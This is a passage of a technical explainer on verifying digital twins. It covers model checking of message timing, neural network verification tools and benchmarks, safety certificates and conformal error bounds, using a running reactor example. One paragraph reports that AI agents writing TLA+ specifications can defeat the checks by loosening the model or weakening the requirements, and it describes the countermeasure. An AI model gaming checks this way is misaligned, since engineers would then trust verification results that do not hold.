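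NASA took a cautious approach with its Space Launch System rocket, relying mainly on a fixed controller. An adaptive part raises the gain when the error is too large and lowers it when it detects unwanted oscillation. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight. If a twin made only limited adjustments to a fixed controller, engineers could likewise calculate the loop's margins at both ends of the permitted range.

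### From simulation to limited authority

Testing should begin in software, where a failure does no harm. The engineers connect the twin and its controller to a simulation of the plant that is separate from the twin's own model. They then vary the coefficients, delay the readings, add a constant sensor error and make the valve stick, one at a time and together. The runs need to be long. In Hussain and colleagues' simulation of the Rohrs example, the adapted parameter took about 23 minutes to approach its limit, although the plant responds within seconds. Software tests can't reveal the effects of anything the plant simulation leaves out, and they include only the message delays that the programmer sets.

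In hardware-in-the-loop testing, real controllers, networks and, where possible, valves run against a simulated plant. The X-15 team had already done computer studies and flown a similar adaptive system on an F-101 jet, but several faults appeared only when they connected the electronics to a full-size mock-up with the X-15's cables, linkages and actuators. The linkages had much more lost motion than the F-101's, and the adaptive system's servos moved faster than the main actuators could follow, which shook the pilot's stick. The team limited the servos' speed and changed how the gain adjusted.

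The plant's physics and surroundings are still simulated at this stage. The X-15 team learned from a flight with the older control system that the aircraft's tail surfaces could resonate, and then had to redesign a filter in the adaptive system. The motor whose arcing started the fatal accident had previously flown at lower altitudes without trouble. The equivalent in a chemical plant might be a pump that interferes with a sensor cable only at full load.

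Next, the twin runs beside the real plant, receiving live data and recording the commands it would give, while the existing controller keeps control. This reveals missing readings, wrong units, actual delays and commands that no operator would accept. The test can't show whether the twin would make the plant unstable, because the twin's commands don't affect its next readings. Suppose the existing controller uses current readings and a gain of 1.05, while the twin would use readings one step old and a gain of 2.1. The temperature stays steady during the test, and the twin's forecasts are accurate. To find the problem, the engineers have to use the measured delay to calculate the range of stable gains, which ends at 2.0.

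The twin should get limited authority only after this, for example to change the existing controller's command by up to 0.2 either way. Its commands then affect the data it receives, so instability in the loop can appear while its effects are small, though they may be too small to notice. In the reactor just described, the twin would make the temperature swing by a little over 0.1 °C either way, which ordinary thermometer noise could hide. The valve commands would show the problem more clearly, as a regular cycle of about one minute that stops when the engineers disconnect the twin. Engineers should find the cause of any such cycle before they widen the limits, because the swing grows with the twin's authority.

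The engineers can then widen the limits in steps, recalculating the margins and repeating the tests each time. A trial at limited authority provides little evidence about rare conditions. Cooling failures in the example reactor happen about once in ten years, so a one-year trial has roughly a 90% chance of including none. The evidence about how the twin handles them will still come from simulation and test rigs.

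## Verifying timing and message order between plant and twin

A trial on the real plant shows only the message delays that occur during it. A command that arrives late only once a year can still cause an accident, so engineers also build a model of the communication and check every order in which the messages could arrive.

### How correct parts fail together

Suppose the example reactor's twin sends the valve a message only when the required coolant flow changes. It orders normal flow, but the network delays the message. The vessel then warms to 5 °C above its set point, and the twin orders full cooling. This message arrives at once and the valve opens, but then the delayed message arrives and the valve returns to normal flow. The twin has already ordered full cooling, so it sends nothing more. In just under five minutes the vessel passes 20 °C above the set point, the point of no return.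 The twin calculated both commands correctly, the network delivered both intact and the valve carried out both, but they arrived in the wrong order.

Delays can also add up to a problem even when every component meets its own time limit. Suppose a reading takes up to 2 seconds to reach the twin, the calculation up to 5, and the command up to 2 to reach the valve. The total of 9 seconds fits the ten-second cycle. But if the twin and the valve's controller each check for new messages only every ten seconds, the reading and the command can each just miss a check and wait ten seconds more. The reading could then be 29 seconds old when the valve moves. That is nearly three steps, enough to destabilise a loop with a gain of 1.05.

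### Searching every order of events

Model checking describes a system as states and transitions. A state gives the value of every variable at one moment, and a transition is a permitted change between states. The checker starts from the initial state, works out every state that could come next, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a state that breaks a requirement, it reports the steps that led there as a counterexample.

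For the reactor's two commands, the state can consist of which commands the twin has sent, which are still in transit, and which one the valve carried out last. If the network may deliver messages in any order, the system has eight reachable states and three possible histories:

| Order of events | Final valve position |
|---|---|
| Send "normal", receive "normal", send "full", receive "full" | Full cooling |
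| Send "normal", send "full", receive "normal", receive "full" | Full cooling |
| Send "normal", send "full", receive "full", receive "normal" | Normal flow |

A test on a quiet network would probably produce only the first history, but the checker always finds all three. If each command carries a timestamp and the valve ignores any command older than the last one it carried out, every history ends with full cooling. If the network can also lose messages, there are 12 reachable states, and the valve can stay at normal flow because the command for full cooling never arrives. Timestamps can't prevent this, so either the twin has to repeat its commands or the valve needs a rule for what to do when it receives nothing.

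Engineers write the requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that the valve never carries out an older command after a newer one. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that every command reaches the valve. One widely used temporal logic is the Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA), which has a specification language, TLA+, and a checker, TLC. TLC explores either all reachable states or those up to a chosen depth, and the number of states grows combinatorially with the size of the model (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Specula*).

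### From a graph of the twin to a state machine

In *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, Huang, Topcu and colleagues apply this method to a whole twin. They start with a probabilistic graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities, such as the plant's condition, a sensor reading, the twin's estimate and a command. An arrow from the reading to the estimate means the estimate depends on the reading. For every quantity sent over a network, they add one node for the value received and another for the channel's condition. The estimate then depends on the reading the twin received, which may not be the latest one the sensor sent.

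They then turn the graph into a state machine. Each quantity gets a transition that updates it, and the arrows pointing to that quantity show which inputs the transition needs. Continuous values become whole numbers, and time advances in steps. The state machine lists the possible outcomes without their probabilities. In one example, a demanding command may reduce a worn plant's health by 1 point or by 5, and the checker tries both. The result shows whether a violation is possible but not how often to expect it, so it can't provide the demand rate needed to choose a SIL.

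Each channel becomes a queue. Sending adds a message to the queue, and receiving removes any waiting message within a set limit, so messages can arrive late or out of order.

The machine also needs fairness assumptions. Without them, the checker would include histories in which the twin never reads its incoming messages, and hardly any requirement that something eventually happens would hold. Huang and colleagues assume that a step which is possible again and again, such as receiving a command, will eventually happen.

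They propose one requirement for every twin, which is that its estimate D must eventually come close to the plant's state S:

eventually, distance(D, S) ≤ ε

Here ε is the acceptable error. *Formal specification and executable analysis of digital twin systems* (2026), which uses a different formal language, Maude, reports that initial mismatches persisted over time, so a twin does not meet this requirement automatically. The requirement is still too weak for control, because it sets no deadline and a twin that matches the plant once and then diverges from it still passes. For the reactor, engineers would want the error to stay below a limit at all times, or to return below it within a stated number of steps.

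### What the checker proves and what engineers assume

Checking the requirement directly is often infeasible, partly because nobody can observe the plant's full state. Huang and colleagues therefore derive it from two smaller claims: the twin's estimate tracks the plant, and the plant responds to commands as the twin expects. They then split these claims into obligations for each transition. The inputs must be valid and come from about the same time, the transition must follow its intended rule, and any model behind the rule must be right. In their drone example, the checker covers the inputs and the rules, while the engineers mostly assume that the models and hardware are right:

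| Part of the loop | Examples of what the checker tests | What engineers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Twin's estimate | Its inputs come from about the same time | The predictive model is right |
| Command | Low estimated health always leads to a cautious manoeuvre | The control logic is right |
| Messages | Old data never overwrite new data | The Bluetooth receivers work |
| Drone | Its structural health never improves by itself | The physical model matches reality |
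| Sensors | Each reading enters the queue when the sensor produces it | The sensors work |

The assumption about the predictive model matters most. If the model in the reactor's twin doesn't include deposits on the cooling surface, every check of message order can pass while the estimate is wrong. The proof shows that the twin will match the plant if its model is right. Evidence that the model is right has to come from validation or, for a neural network, partly from checks of the network itself.

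### An outdated command in a drone's twin

The drone carries Bluetooth sensors. Its twin runs on a separate computer, estimates the drone's structural health and chooses between cautious and aggressive manoeuvres. One requirement was that each command the drone executes have a later timestamp than the one before.

TLC found a counterexample. The drone had received no command, so it executed a default manoeuvre. The twin then sent a command with the same timestamp as the default, and the drone executed that too. The drone accepted commands without comparing timestamps, so an older command could also have replaced a newer one. Huang and colleagues added a test that accepts a command only if its timestamp is strictly later than that of the last one received. They note that the omission had not been obvious when they wrote the specification.

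The search took 15 hours on a 64-core machine, although the baseline model was small. It had two sensors, and the drone's health could only be 0, 1 or 2.

| Version of the model | Distinct states | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.6 million | 15 |
| Health starts at 3 instead of 2 | 24.7 million | 45 |
| Three sensors instead of two | 13.5 million | 48 |
| Longer maximum message delay | 15.3 million | 39 |
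| More sensor noise | 15.8 million | 17 |
| Drone's response split into two transitions | 1.2 million | 2 |

Huang and colleagues argue that small models are still useful because many errors show up in small cases. Engineers can replace a long numerical range with a few values that represent different situations, such as healthy, worn and failed. This is sensible, but it doesn't prove that larger systems are correct, because an error that needs four messages in transit won't appear in a model that allows only three.

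The large drop in the last row is odd. In the baseline, the drone executes a command and its health changes in a single transition. Splitting that transition in two lets other events happen in between, which would normally add states. Huang and colleagues suggest that finer steps let TLC simplify the search. The split model may instead exclude some of the original's behaviour, and engineers should rule that out before they rely on the faster check.

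### Checking a timestamp at the right moment

A timestamp check can fail if something changes between the check and the action. An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began this way on 19 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several independent programs were updating the directory that tells other software where to find a database service. One program checked that its plan for the directory was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays. During those delays, another program applied a much newer plan. The slow program then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because its check was out of date. A clean-up process deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service's regional endpoint, and operators had to repair the directory by hand. Customers had trouble reaching the database for almost three hours,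 and problems with other services lasted until the next afternoon.

The drone's corrected specification tests the timestamp and accepts the command in one transition, so nothing can happen in between. If the real code tests the timestamp, waits for another task and then acts, it can fail as AWS's program did, even though the specification still passes. Engineers should combine actions into one transition only where the code also prevents anything from happening between them.

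The newest command can also be too old to use. If the reactor's network stalls for five minutes and then delivers the last command sent before the stall, that command passes the drone's timestamp test. The valve therefore also needs a limit on the age of commands, and the twin needs a similar limit on the age of its data. *Twinning for Space-Air-Ground-Sea Integrated Networks* (2025) describes the age of twin, which is the time since the twin's last update, and measures of how far the twin's state has moved from the plant's during the delay. The latter measures are more directly relevant to safety, but they require a trustworthy measurement of the plant.

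### A truck's twin that responded too slowly

Eindhoven University of Technology has a scaled-down distribution centre with a self-driving truck about one-thirteenth of full size. The truck's twin has four programs: a path planner, a controller, a 3D simulation and a server that passes messages between the planner and the controller. No program coordinates their timing, and the simulated truck always crashed before it reached its dock.

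In *Verification of Digital Twins through Statistical Model Checking*, Gunasekaran and Haverkort logged about 50,000 messages and other events from a three-minute run. One delay averaged 42 milliseconds but ranged from 4 to 484. They built a state machine with clocks and analysed it using statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations to estimate how often a requirement holds. This method needs much less memory than an exhaustive search and can use the measured spread of delays, but it can miss rare failures.

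In a later study, *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical & Statistical Model Checking*, Gunasekaran and Haverkort (2025) added an exhaustive search that used an average value for each delay. Four of the six functional requirements held, including freedom from deadlock, a state in which the system can't continue. The requirement that the path planner's requests always get an answer failed, and the search ran out of memory while checking that every simulation eventually ends. All five timing requirements failed, but one of them held at least 99.8% of the time in the statistical check. Gunasekaran and Haverkort trust the statistical result more because it used the measured delays. An exhaustive search can therefore give the wrong answer when it uses average delays.

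The longest gap between the controller's commands was about 1.39 seconds. In that time, a full-size truck at walking pace would travel about two metres without a new steering command. In the earlier study, Gunasekaran and Haverkort varied the delays in their model. Speeding up the server's messages reduced the longest gap only to 1.30 seconds, while speeding up the 3D simulation's messages reduced it to 0.08 seconds. This makes slow messages a plausible cause of the crashes, but they didn't report testing faster messages on the twin itself. Their model also leaves out the physical truck and its exchange of data with the twin.

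The 1.39-second gap is an estimate from simulated runs, and a longer one may be possible. Engineers need a firm limit to choose a stable gain for the reactor. To get one, they should give an exhaustive checker each component's guaranteed maximum delay.

### Twins that depend on other twins

When several twins share equipment, a proof about one can depend on what the others do. Suppose two copies of the example reactor share a coolant main, and engineers verified each twin assuming that its valve can always raise the flow by 2. If the main can raise the total flow by only 3 and both reactors overheat at the same time, each gets an increase of 1.5, and the point of no return falls from 20 °C to 15 °C above the set point. Both twins would then wrongly classify a temperature 17 °C above the set point as recoverable.

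Khedr, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A System-of-Systems Case Study for the Verification of Composed Digital Twins*, studied a simulated greenhouse in which each plant pot has a twin that recommends when to water. The pots share data on temperature, humidity and light, and a planned coordinating twin would allocate water among them. Khedr and colleagues wrote formal models of the pot, its decision service and the shared environment, with requirements such as "soil moisture stays between 0 and 100%". A tool then generated the conditions each model had to meet to be correct.

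The main functions passed, but nearly half of the 49 statements for the central pot program remained unchecked because they involved live input values that weren't available to the tool in advance. Engineers could state a permitted range for each input and prove the program correct within it, but something would then have to reject values outside the range while the system runs.

Khedr and colleagues did not verify the combined system. They warn that small prediction errors in each pot's twin could grow when the pots compete for water, and that a decision that is safe for one pot may conflict with decisions for others. The predictions also depend on accurate environmental data, but the models don't yet state this assumption formally. In their design, a simple controller in each pot enforces the moisture limits and accepts the twin's advice only within a safe range. This protects the pot from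 bad advice, but not from a shortage if other pots have already used the water.

### From a verified specification to running code

A specification is a simplified description of the software, and programmers still have to write the code. Huang and colleagues treat checking the code against the specification as a separate task. If the drone's programmers forgot the timestamp test, the drone would still execute old commands even though the verified specification was correct.

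Engineers can look for such differences using trace validation. They record what the running software does, then check whether the specification allows each recorded sequence. *OmniLink* (2026) describes this as a complement to model checking, which examines only the model. For the reactor, the records would show each command's timestamp, when it arrived and when the valve moved. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024), trace validation exposed a serious safety bug in software that several organisations can use to share secure applications. The team also substantially changed its specification, which hadn't accurately described the code.

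Trace validation can also miss faults. If the valve's code mishandles a command that arrives during a restart, and no restart occurs while the engineers are recording, the records will still match the specification. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) used a related method, replaying histories from the model in the real code, and reports that it can miss behaviour that the specification leaves out. It also covers only safety properties, because requirements that something eventually happens are hard to test this way.

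Another obstacle has been that writing a detailed specification of existing code could take experts months. The AI agents that Cheng and colleagues describe now do this automatically. They read the code, write a TLA+ model and requirements, compare the model with recorded runs and search it for violations. They found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and reproduced every one in the real code. An agent can defeat these checks by loosening the model until it allows every recorded run, or by weakening the requirements. Cheng and colleagues counter the loosening by also running the model checker, because a model that allows too much tends to reach forbidden states. They tested databases and other concurrent software. A twin's specification also needs a model of the plant, which the agents can't derive from the control code alone.

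Even code that matches its specification can behave differently on real hardware. Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that a property proved on a model carries over only if the running system keeps to the model's timing and order of events. In his example, a spacecraft's twin predicts the craft's condition between radio updates. Small errors may build up over months even though each update meets its error limit, or a ground station may fail and leave the twin predicting for longer than its model is valid. Engineers therefore have to measure delays and errors over long periods of operation and compare them with the limits they gave the checker.

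## Verifying learned models inside the loop

The proof about message order in the drone's twin depends on the twin's predictive model being correct. If that model is a neural network, engineers can't confirm this by reading equations. They can still prove that some properties of the network hold for every input in a given range, including untested inputs.

### The predictor, the controller and the loop

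The network may predict the plant's behavior or control the plant, or one network may do each job. The properties worth proving differ in each case.

| Target | A property to prove for the example reactor | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network that predicts the plant | More coolant never gives a higher predicted temperature | Whether the vessel behaves as predicted |
| Network that controls the plant | The command is full cooling whenever the vessel is over 12 °C too warm | Whether full cooling is enough |
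| Controller and plant model in a loop | From any start within 1 °C of the set point, the temperature never goes more than 10 °C above it | Whether the plant model is right |

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between checking a trained network by itself and checking it as a feedback controller, where the specification concerns the states of a plant model. Researchers call these open-loop and closed-loop verification. The closed-loop problem is often harder, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), but it matters most for safety. The reactor that oscillated because of late readings had an exact model and a reasonable control rule, so each would have passed a check on its own. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue more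 generally that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the system's requirements and to assumptions about its environment.

### Enclosing every possible state

Reachability analysis starts with a set that contains every state the plant might be in. The analysis passes this set through the controller to compute a set containing every possible command, then passes the states and commands through the plant model to compute a set containing every possible next state. It repeats this for each time step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for the period analysed.

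The sets are usually somewhat too large, because exact ones take a lot of computation. This can't produce a false proof, but it can stop the tool from proving something true. The excess often begins inside the network. Many networks are built from units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If one such unit receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to the absolute value of x. When x is between −1 and 1, the sum is therefore at most 1. A tool that bounds each unit separately gets a maximum of 1 for each and 2 for the sum, even though the two outputs are never both positive.

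The same thing happens between controller and plant. Suppose the reactor starts within 1 °C of its set point, there is no disturbance, and engineers have proved that a neural controller's command is always within 0.1 of 1.9x. Write e for that small difference:

next x = 1.05x − 0.5(1.9x + e) = 0.1x − 0.5e

The next deviation is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 °C. A cruder tool might record only that x is between −1 and 1 and that u is between −2 and 2. It would then have to allow for any combination of the two:

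1.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.05 °C

This worst case combines the warmest vessel with the least coolant, which the controller never does.

The next step starts from the enlarged set, so the excess accumulates. The careful bound shrinks to 0.065 °C at the second step and then settles just below 0.06 °C. The crude bound grows to 3.15 °C at the second step and passes 20 °C, the point of no return, at the fourteenth, after 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The crude tool can then no longer rule out a runaway, even though the vessel is at its set point. Real tools keep more of the relation between x and u, for example by storing both as formulas in the same unknowns, but they must still approximate the curved or bent parts. Each approximation adds a little excess, which an unstable plant magnifies.

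Tools can also split the starting set. If the crude tool divides the range from −1 to 1 into 20 equal slices and treats each separately, its bound on the next deviation drops from 2.05 to about 0.25 °C. This takes little computation with one variable, but six variables with 20 slices each would make 64 million boxes.

Unrolling the loop in this way covers only a limited time. To cover unlimited time, engineers can divide the states into finitely many cells and work out which cells the system can move to from each one, as *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* describes. They can also look for a certificate.

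### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B of the plant's state that separates the states the plant can reach from the unsafe ones. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or negative at every starting state.
2. B is positive at every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative at the next step.

Together they prove that the plant never becomes unsafe, however long it runs. For the reactor, try B = |x| − 10, with the same controller, a valve limited to 2 and disturbances of up to 0.2 °C per step. The hardest case for the third condition is a vessel exactly 10 °C too warm. The valve is then fully open:

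1.05 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 = 9.7 °C

The deviation stays within 10 °C, and the same holds on the cold side. Checking a single step therefore covers all future steps. A barrier at 18 °C would fail, because a deviation of 18 °C grows to 18.1 °C in the next step. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) applies a closely related idea, the inductive invariant, to a neural controller and its environment together.

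A Lyapunov certificate shows that the plant settles. It is a function V that is zero at the set point, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If the controller sets u to exactly 1.9x and there is no disturbance, a small deviation x shrinks to a tenth of its size each step, so V = |x| works. But the controller's error can be as large as 0.1, so V is guaranteed to shrink only while the deviation is above about 0.06 °C. The certificate then proves that the vessel's temperature gets that close to the set point, but not that it gets any closer.

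Guessing such a function is easy with one variable but very hard with six, so engineers can instead train a neural network to be the certificate. They penalise it wherever it breaks a condition at a sampled state, search for further violations, add those to the training data and repeat. The result is only a candidate, since a violation may lie between the samples, so a verification tool must check the conditions at every state in the region. Engineers can make this possible by combining the certificate, controller and plant model into one large network and checking its output as they would for any open-loop network. If the tool finds a violation, the certificate is wrong, but the loop may still be safe and another certificate might prove it. A safety filter can also use a certificate while the plant is running.

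### What the tools can prove about a network alone

The yearly competition VNN-COMP gives each tool a neural network, a range of inputs and a statement about the outputs. The tool has a limited time to prove the statement or find an input that breaks it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools competed in the main track in July 2026, on 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had listed 16 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%.

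Some of these networks make predictions of the kind a digital twin makes. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks, with up to 262,000 parameters, that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. The statements to prove or disprove included monotonicity, robustness to changed readings, and limits on the prediction's range for certain inputs. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 statements and disproving 17. In another benchmark, tools checked whether networks that predict how power should flow through a grid could make predictions that break physical limits by more than a tolerance. The winner solved 68 of the 69 problems.

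A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 38 of 60 on much smaller image networks in a benchmark that deliberately included hard cases. For a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, some of the original checks took days or never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 of those problems within a limit of just under two minutes per problem.

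The tools also make mistakes. The organisers marked 94 results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until tools routinely produce such proofs, an assessor should ask for the same result from two independently written tools.

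A subtler problem is that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on a computer that rounds. In a cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 34 statements and two other tools found counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so at least one problem received contradictory answers, and the organisers penalised neither. The rules allow this when a counterexample violates the statement only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Engineers can avoid such borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, such as 9.9 °C when the requirement is 10 °C.

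Two benchmarks tested learned certificates. In the first, each network combined a certificate with a controller and a plant model that had two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The second tested whether a Lyapunov certificate holds for a small drone in 80 regions of its state space. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed this benchmark, and Vibecheck solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Only two other tools gave any valid answers, finding 9 and 8 counterexamples but no proofs.

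The plant model in the drone benchmark resembles a neural twin because it is a neural network trained to approximate the drone's equations. The 68 proofs are about that network, so anyone applying them to a drone would also have to bound the difference between the network and the drone.

### What the tools can prove about a loop

A separate competition covers neural controllers in closed loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, far smaller than the largest networks that tools can analyse in isolation. The table gives the time each of three tools took to prove a property:

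| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Drone reaches and holds its altitude within 5 seconds | 33 s | 58 min | No proof |
| Double pendulum stays within limits for 1 second | No proof | 67 s | 14 min |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
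| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit for 40 seconds | No proof | No result listed | No proof |
| Cart balances a pole | 227 s, smaller starting set | No proof | No result listed |

No tool is best in every case, and the failures resemble the crude calculation for the reactor. Simulations of the spacecraft look stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this frequency makes the enclosures too large. CORA succeeded on the cart only after the starting range of each of the four variables was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach could prove the drone's property only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume. An assessor should therefore check which starting states a "verified"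 result covers.

Finding a violation is usually much quicker than proving that none exists. CORA and CROWN-Reach took less than a quarter of a second to show that an aircraft collision-avoidance system fails at some initial climb rates.

The result can also depend on how the tool represents timing. Three tools proved that a pendulum's controller, which updates its command every 0.05 seconds, brings the pendulum into a safe range in time. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously and found a violation. Both results are correct for the timing modelled, but only the proof applies to a loop in which a computer updates the command at intervals.

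The tools gave essentially the same verdicts as in 2025 on the same 12 benchmarks, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some. For now, engineers probably gain more by making the controller easier to verify than by waiting for better tools. The two robot controllers in the table have the same architecture, but CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points.

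### Checking a neural twin against contracts

A twin is often too large for these methods, or its supplier won't let engineers inspect it. Naeem and Seceleanu (2025), in *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins*, treat such a twin as a black box. They write contracts that each pair an assumption about the inputs with a guarantee about the outputs, and express them as state machines with clocks in the model checker UPPAAL. A program runs the twin on chosen inputs, smooths the inputs and outputs with a moving average, and passes them to UPPAAL, which reports any breach of a contract.

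Their case is a neural twin of a wood-fired boiler. The twin predicts temperatures, the remaining wood and water, and signals such as alarms and requests for more wood. Naeem and Seceleanu wrote 14 contracts: three on monotonicity, ten on functions and one on infrastructure, which says that the burner must shut down if a critical alarm lasts more than five minutes. They report three breaches:

- **Temperature:** the burner cooled, at times to below the boiling point, but the predicted boiler temperature didn't change. Naeem and Seceleanu conclude that the twin had not learned the heat transfer accurately.
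- **Wood:** noise in a signal made the twin request wood when it had enough.
- **Water:** interference set off the low-water alarm and shut the burner down, although there was enough water.

These findings are useful, and the method needs no access to the network. But UPPAAL explores only the contract's state machines, using outputs the twin has already produced. If the twin misbehaves at an input nobody simulated, the check will miss it. The method is closer to automated testing than to the proofs above, which cover every input in a range.

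The contracts can be wrong too. One requires the boiler's temperature to rise and fall with the burner's. If the burner cools from 95 to 90 °C while the boiler is at 60 °C, the boiler should keep warming, so a correct twin would break the contract. The published query for false alarms has a logical error. It checks whether the system can reach a state in which "enough water" implies an alarm or a shutdown, which is true of any state with too little water. Replacing "implies" with "and" would make it check for false alarms as intended. Someone who knows the plant should review each contract before anyone acts on a pass or a breach.

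### Bounding the next error from past errors

Conformal prediction also works without examining the model's internals, but it gives a probability that the error stays within a bound. Suppose engineers make 99 two-minute test runs of the reactor, record the twin's largest forecast error in each, and find that the biggest of the 99 errors is 1.8 °C. If the next run is comparable with these, each of the 100 runs has a 1 in 100 chance of having the biggest error. The next run's error therefore has a 99% chance of being at most 1.8 °C. More generally, the kth smallest of n errors bounds the next one with probability k/(n + 1), so the next error has a 98% chance of being at most the second biggest of the 99.

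"Comparable" here means that the runs are exchangeable: shuffling their order wouldn't change the probability of any set of results. The method requires no other assumptions about the model or the errors, which makes it attractive for neural networks.

The 99% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected, so the bound from their own set may cover less than 99% of future runs. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses a stricter guarantee, which holds for the calibration data actually collected but requires independent runs. For the reactor, the chance that 99 independent runs all miss the worst 1% of errors is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. To be 95% confident that the bound covers at least 99% of future runs, the engineers need 299 runs. The bound still doesn't limit the size of errors in the remaining 1%.

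In a control loop, engineers who rely on the bound to change the controller can make later runs incomparable with the calibration runs. Suppose the coolant's true effect is 0.4 but the twin uses 0.5, so its one-step forecast is wrong by 0.1 °C for each unit of u. During calibration, a gentle controller keeps u between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives an error bound of 0.05 °C. Because this bound is small, the engineers install a controller that uses the valve's full range. The error can now reach 0.2 °C, four times the bound, although neither the model nor the vessel has changed. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous shift, because it comes from a change to the controller. Drift in the plant has a similar effect. If deposits lower the true value to 0.3, even the gentle controller produces errors of up to 0.1 °C.

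Engineers can respond in several ways:

- **Start again with the final controller.** *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) fixes the controller first, then runs it from fresh random starting states and counts the unsafe runs. This is the simplest remedy, but every change to the controller requires new runs. If the runs are simulated, the result applies to the simulation.
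- **Add an allowance for the change.** *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) enlarges the old bound in proportion to the largest difference between the new controller's commands and the old one's. For the reactor, that difference is at most 1.5, so the new bound is 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.2 °C, which is exactly right. But the calculation needs the factor of 0.1, and the engineers would know that only if they already had a limit on the model's error. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise assumes that some such limit exists.
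- **Reweight the old runs.** Runs that resemble what the new controller will do count for more. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the weights are hard to calculate in practice, especially with many variables. They also can't help if the new controller takes the plant somewhere the old one never went.
- **Repeat until nothing changes.** *Who Moved My Distribution?* looks for a safety margin that still fits the data produced by the controller using it.
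- **Adjust the bound as errors arrive.** This can cope with unexpected drift, but it responds only after the forecast has been wrong, which may be too late for a vessel near its point of no return.

For a plant that can run away, it is probably best to start again with the final controller and add an allowance for any small change made afterwards.

### From the model to the plant

The barrier at 10 °C shows what a proof about a model is worth. At the barrier, the model takes a vessel that is 10 °C too warm to 9.5 °C if there is no disturbance. Suppose the real vessel's next temperature never differs from the model's by more than m:

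9.5 + m ≤ 10, so m ≤ 0.5 °C

If the engineers can show that m is at most 0.5 °C everywhere within the barrier, the proof holds for the real vessel too. The 0.5 °C has to cover everything the model leaves out, including disturbances, wear and a valve that opens less than it should. If deposits cut the coolant's effect from 0.5 to 0.3, full cooling removes 0.4 °C less per step than the model predicts. That leaves 0.1 °C for everything else, so a warm feed that adds 0.2 °C per step would break the guarantee.

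The limit on m has to come from measurements, so the guarantee depends on their quality. This reactor's validation tests stopped at 8 °C above the set point, so there is no evidence for the last 2 °C before the barrier. The twin runs 360 times an hour, so if m stays below 0.5 °C on 99% of steps, it will exceed that limit about 3.6 times an hour. The engineers should therefore bound the largest mismatch in a whole run rather than the mismatch at most steps. They should also treat the final guarantee as a probability, even though the proof itself is exact.

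Without a limit on the mismatch between the model and the vessel, the proof supports no firm conclusion about the vessel, however large the network or long the period it covers. It still rules out faults that would appear even if the model were perfect, such as a controller that closes the valve at one unusual temperature. A counterexample may be more useful than such a proof, because it gives engineers a specific starting state and sequence of commands to try in a more detailed simulation or on a test rig.

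## Checking and limiting commands before they reach the plant

Proving a learned controller safe is often impractical, so engineers can put a small component between the controller and the plant and verify that component instead. If it blocks every command that could put the plant in an unrecoverable state, the controller can be badly wrong without causing an accident.

### A verified backup and a switch

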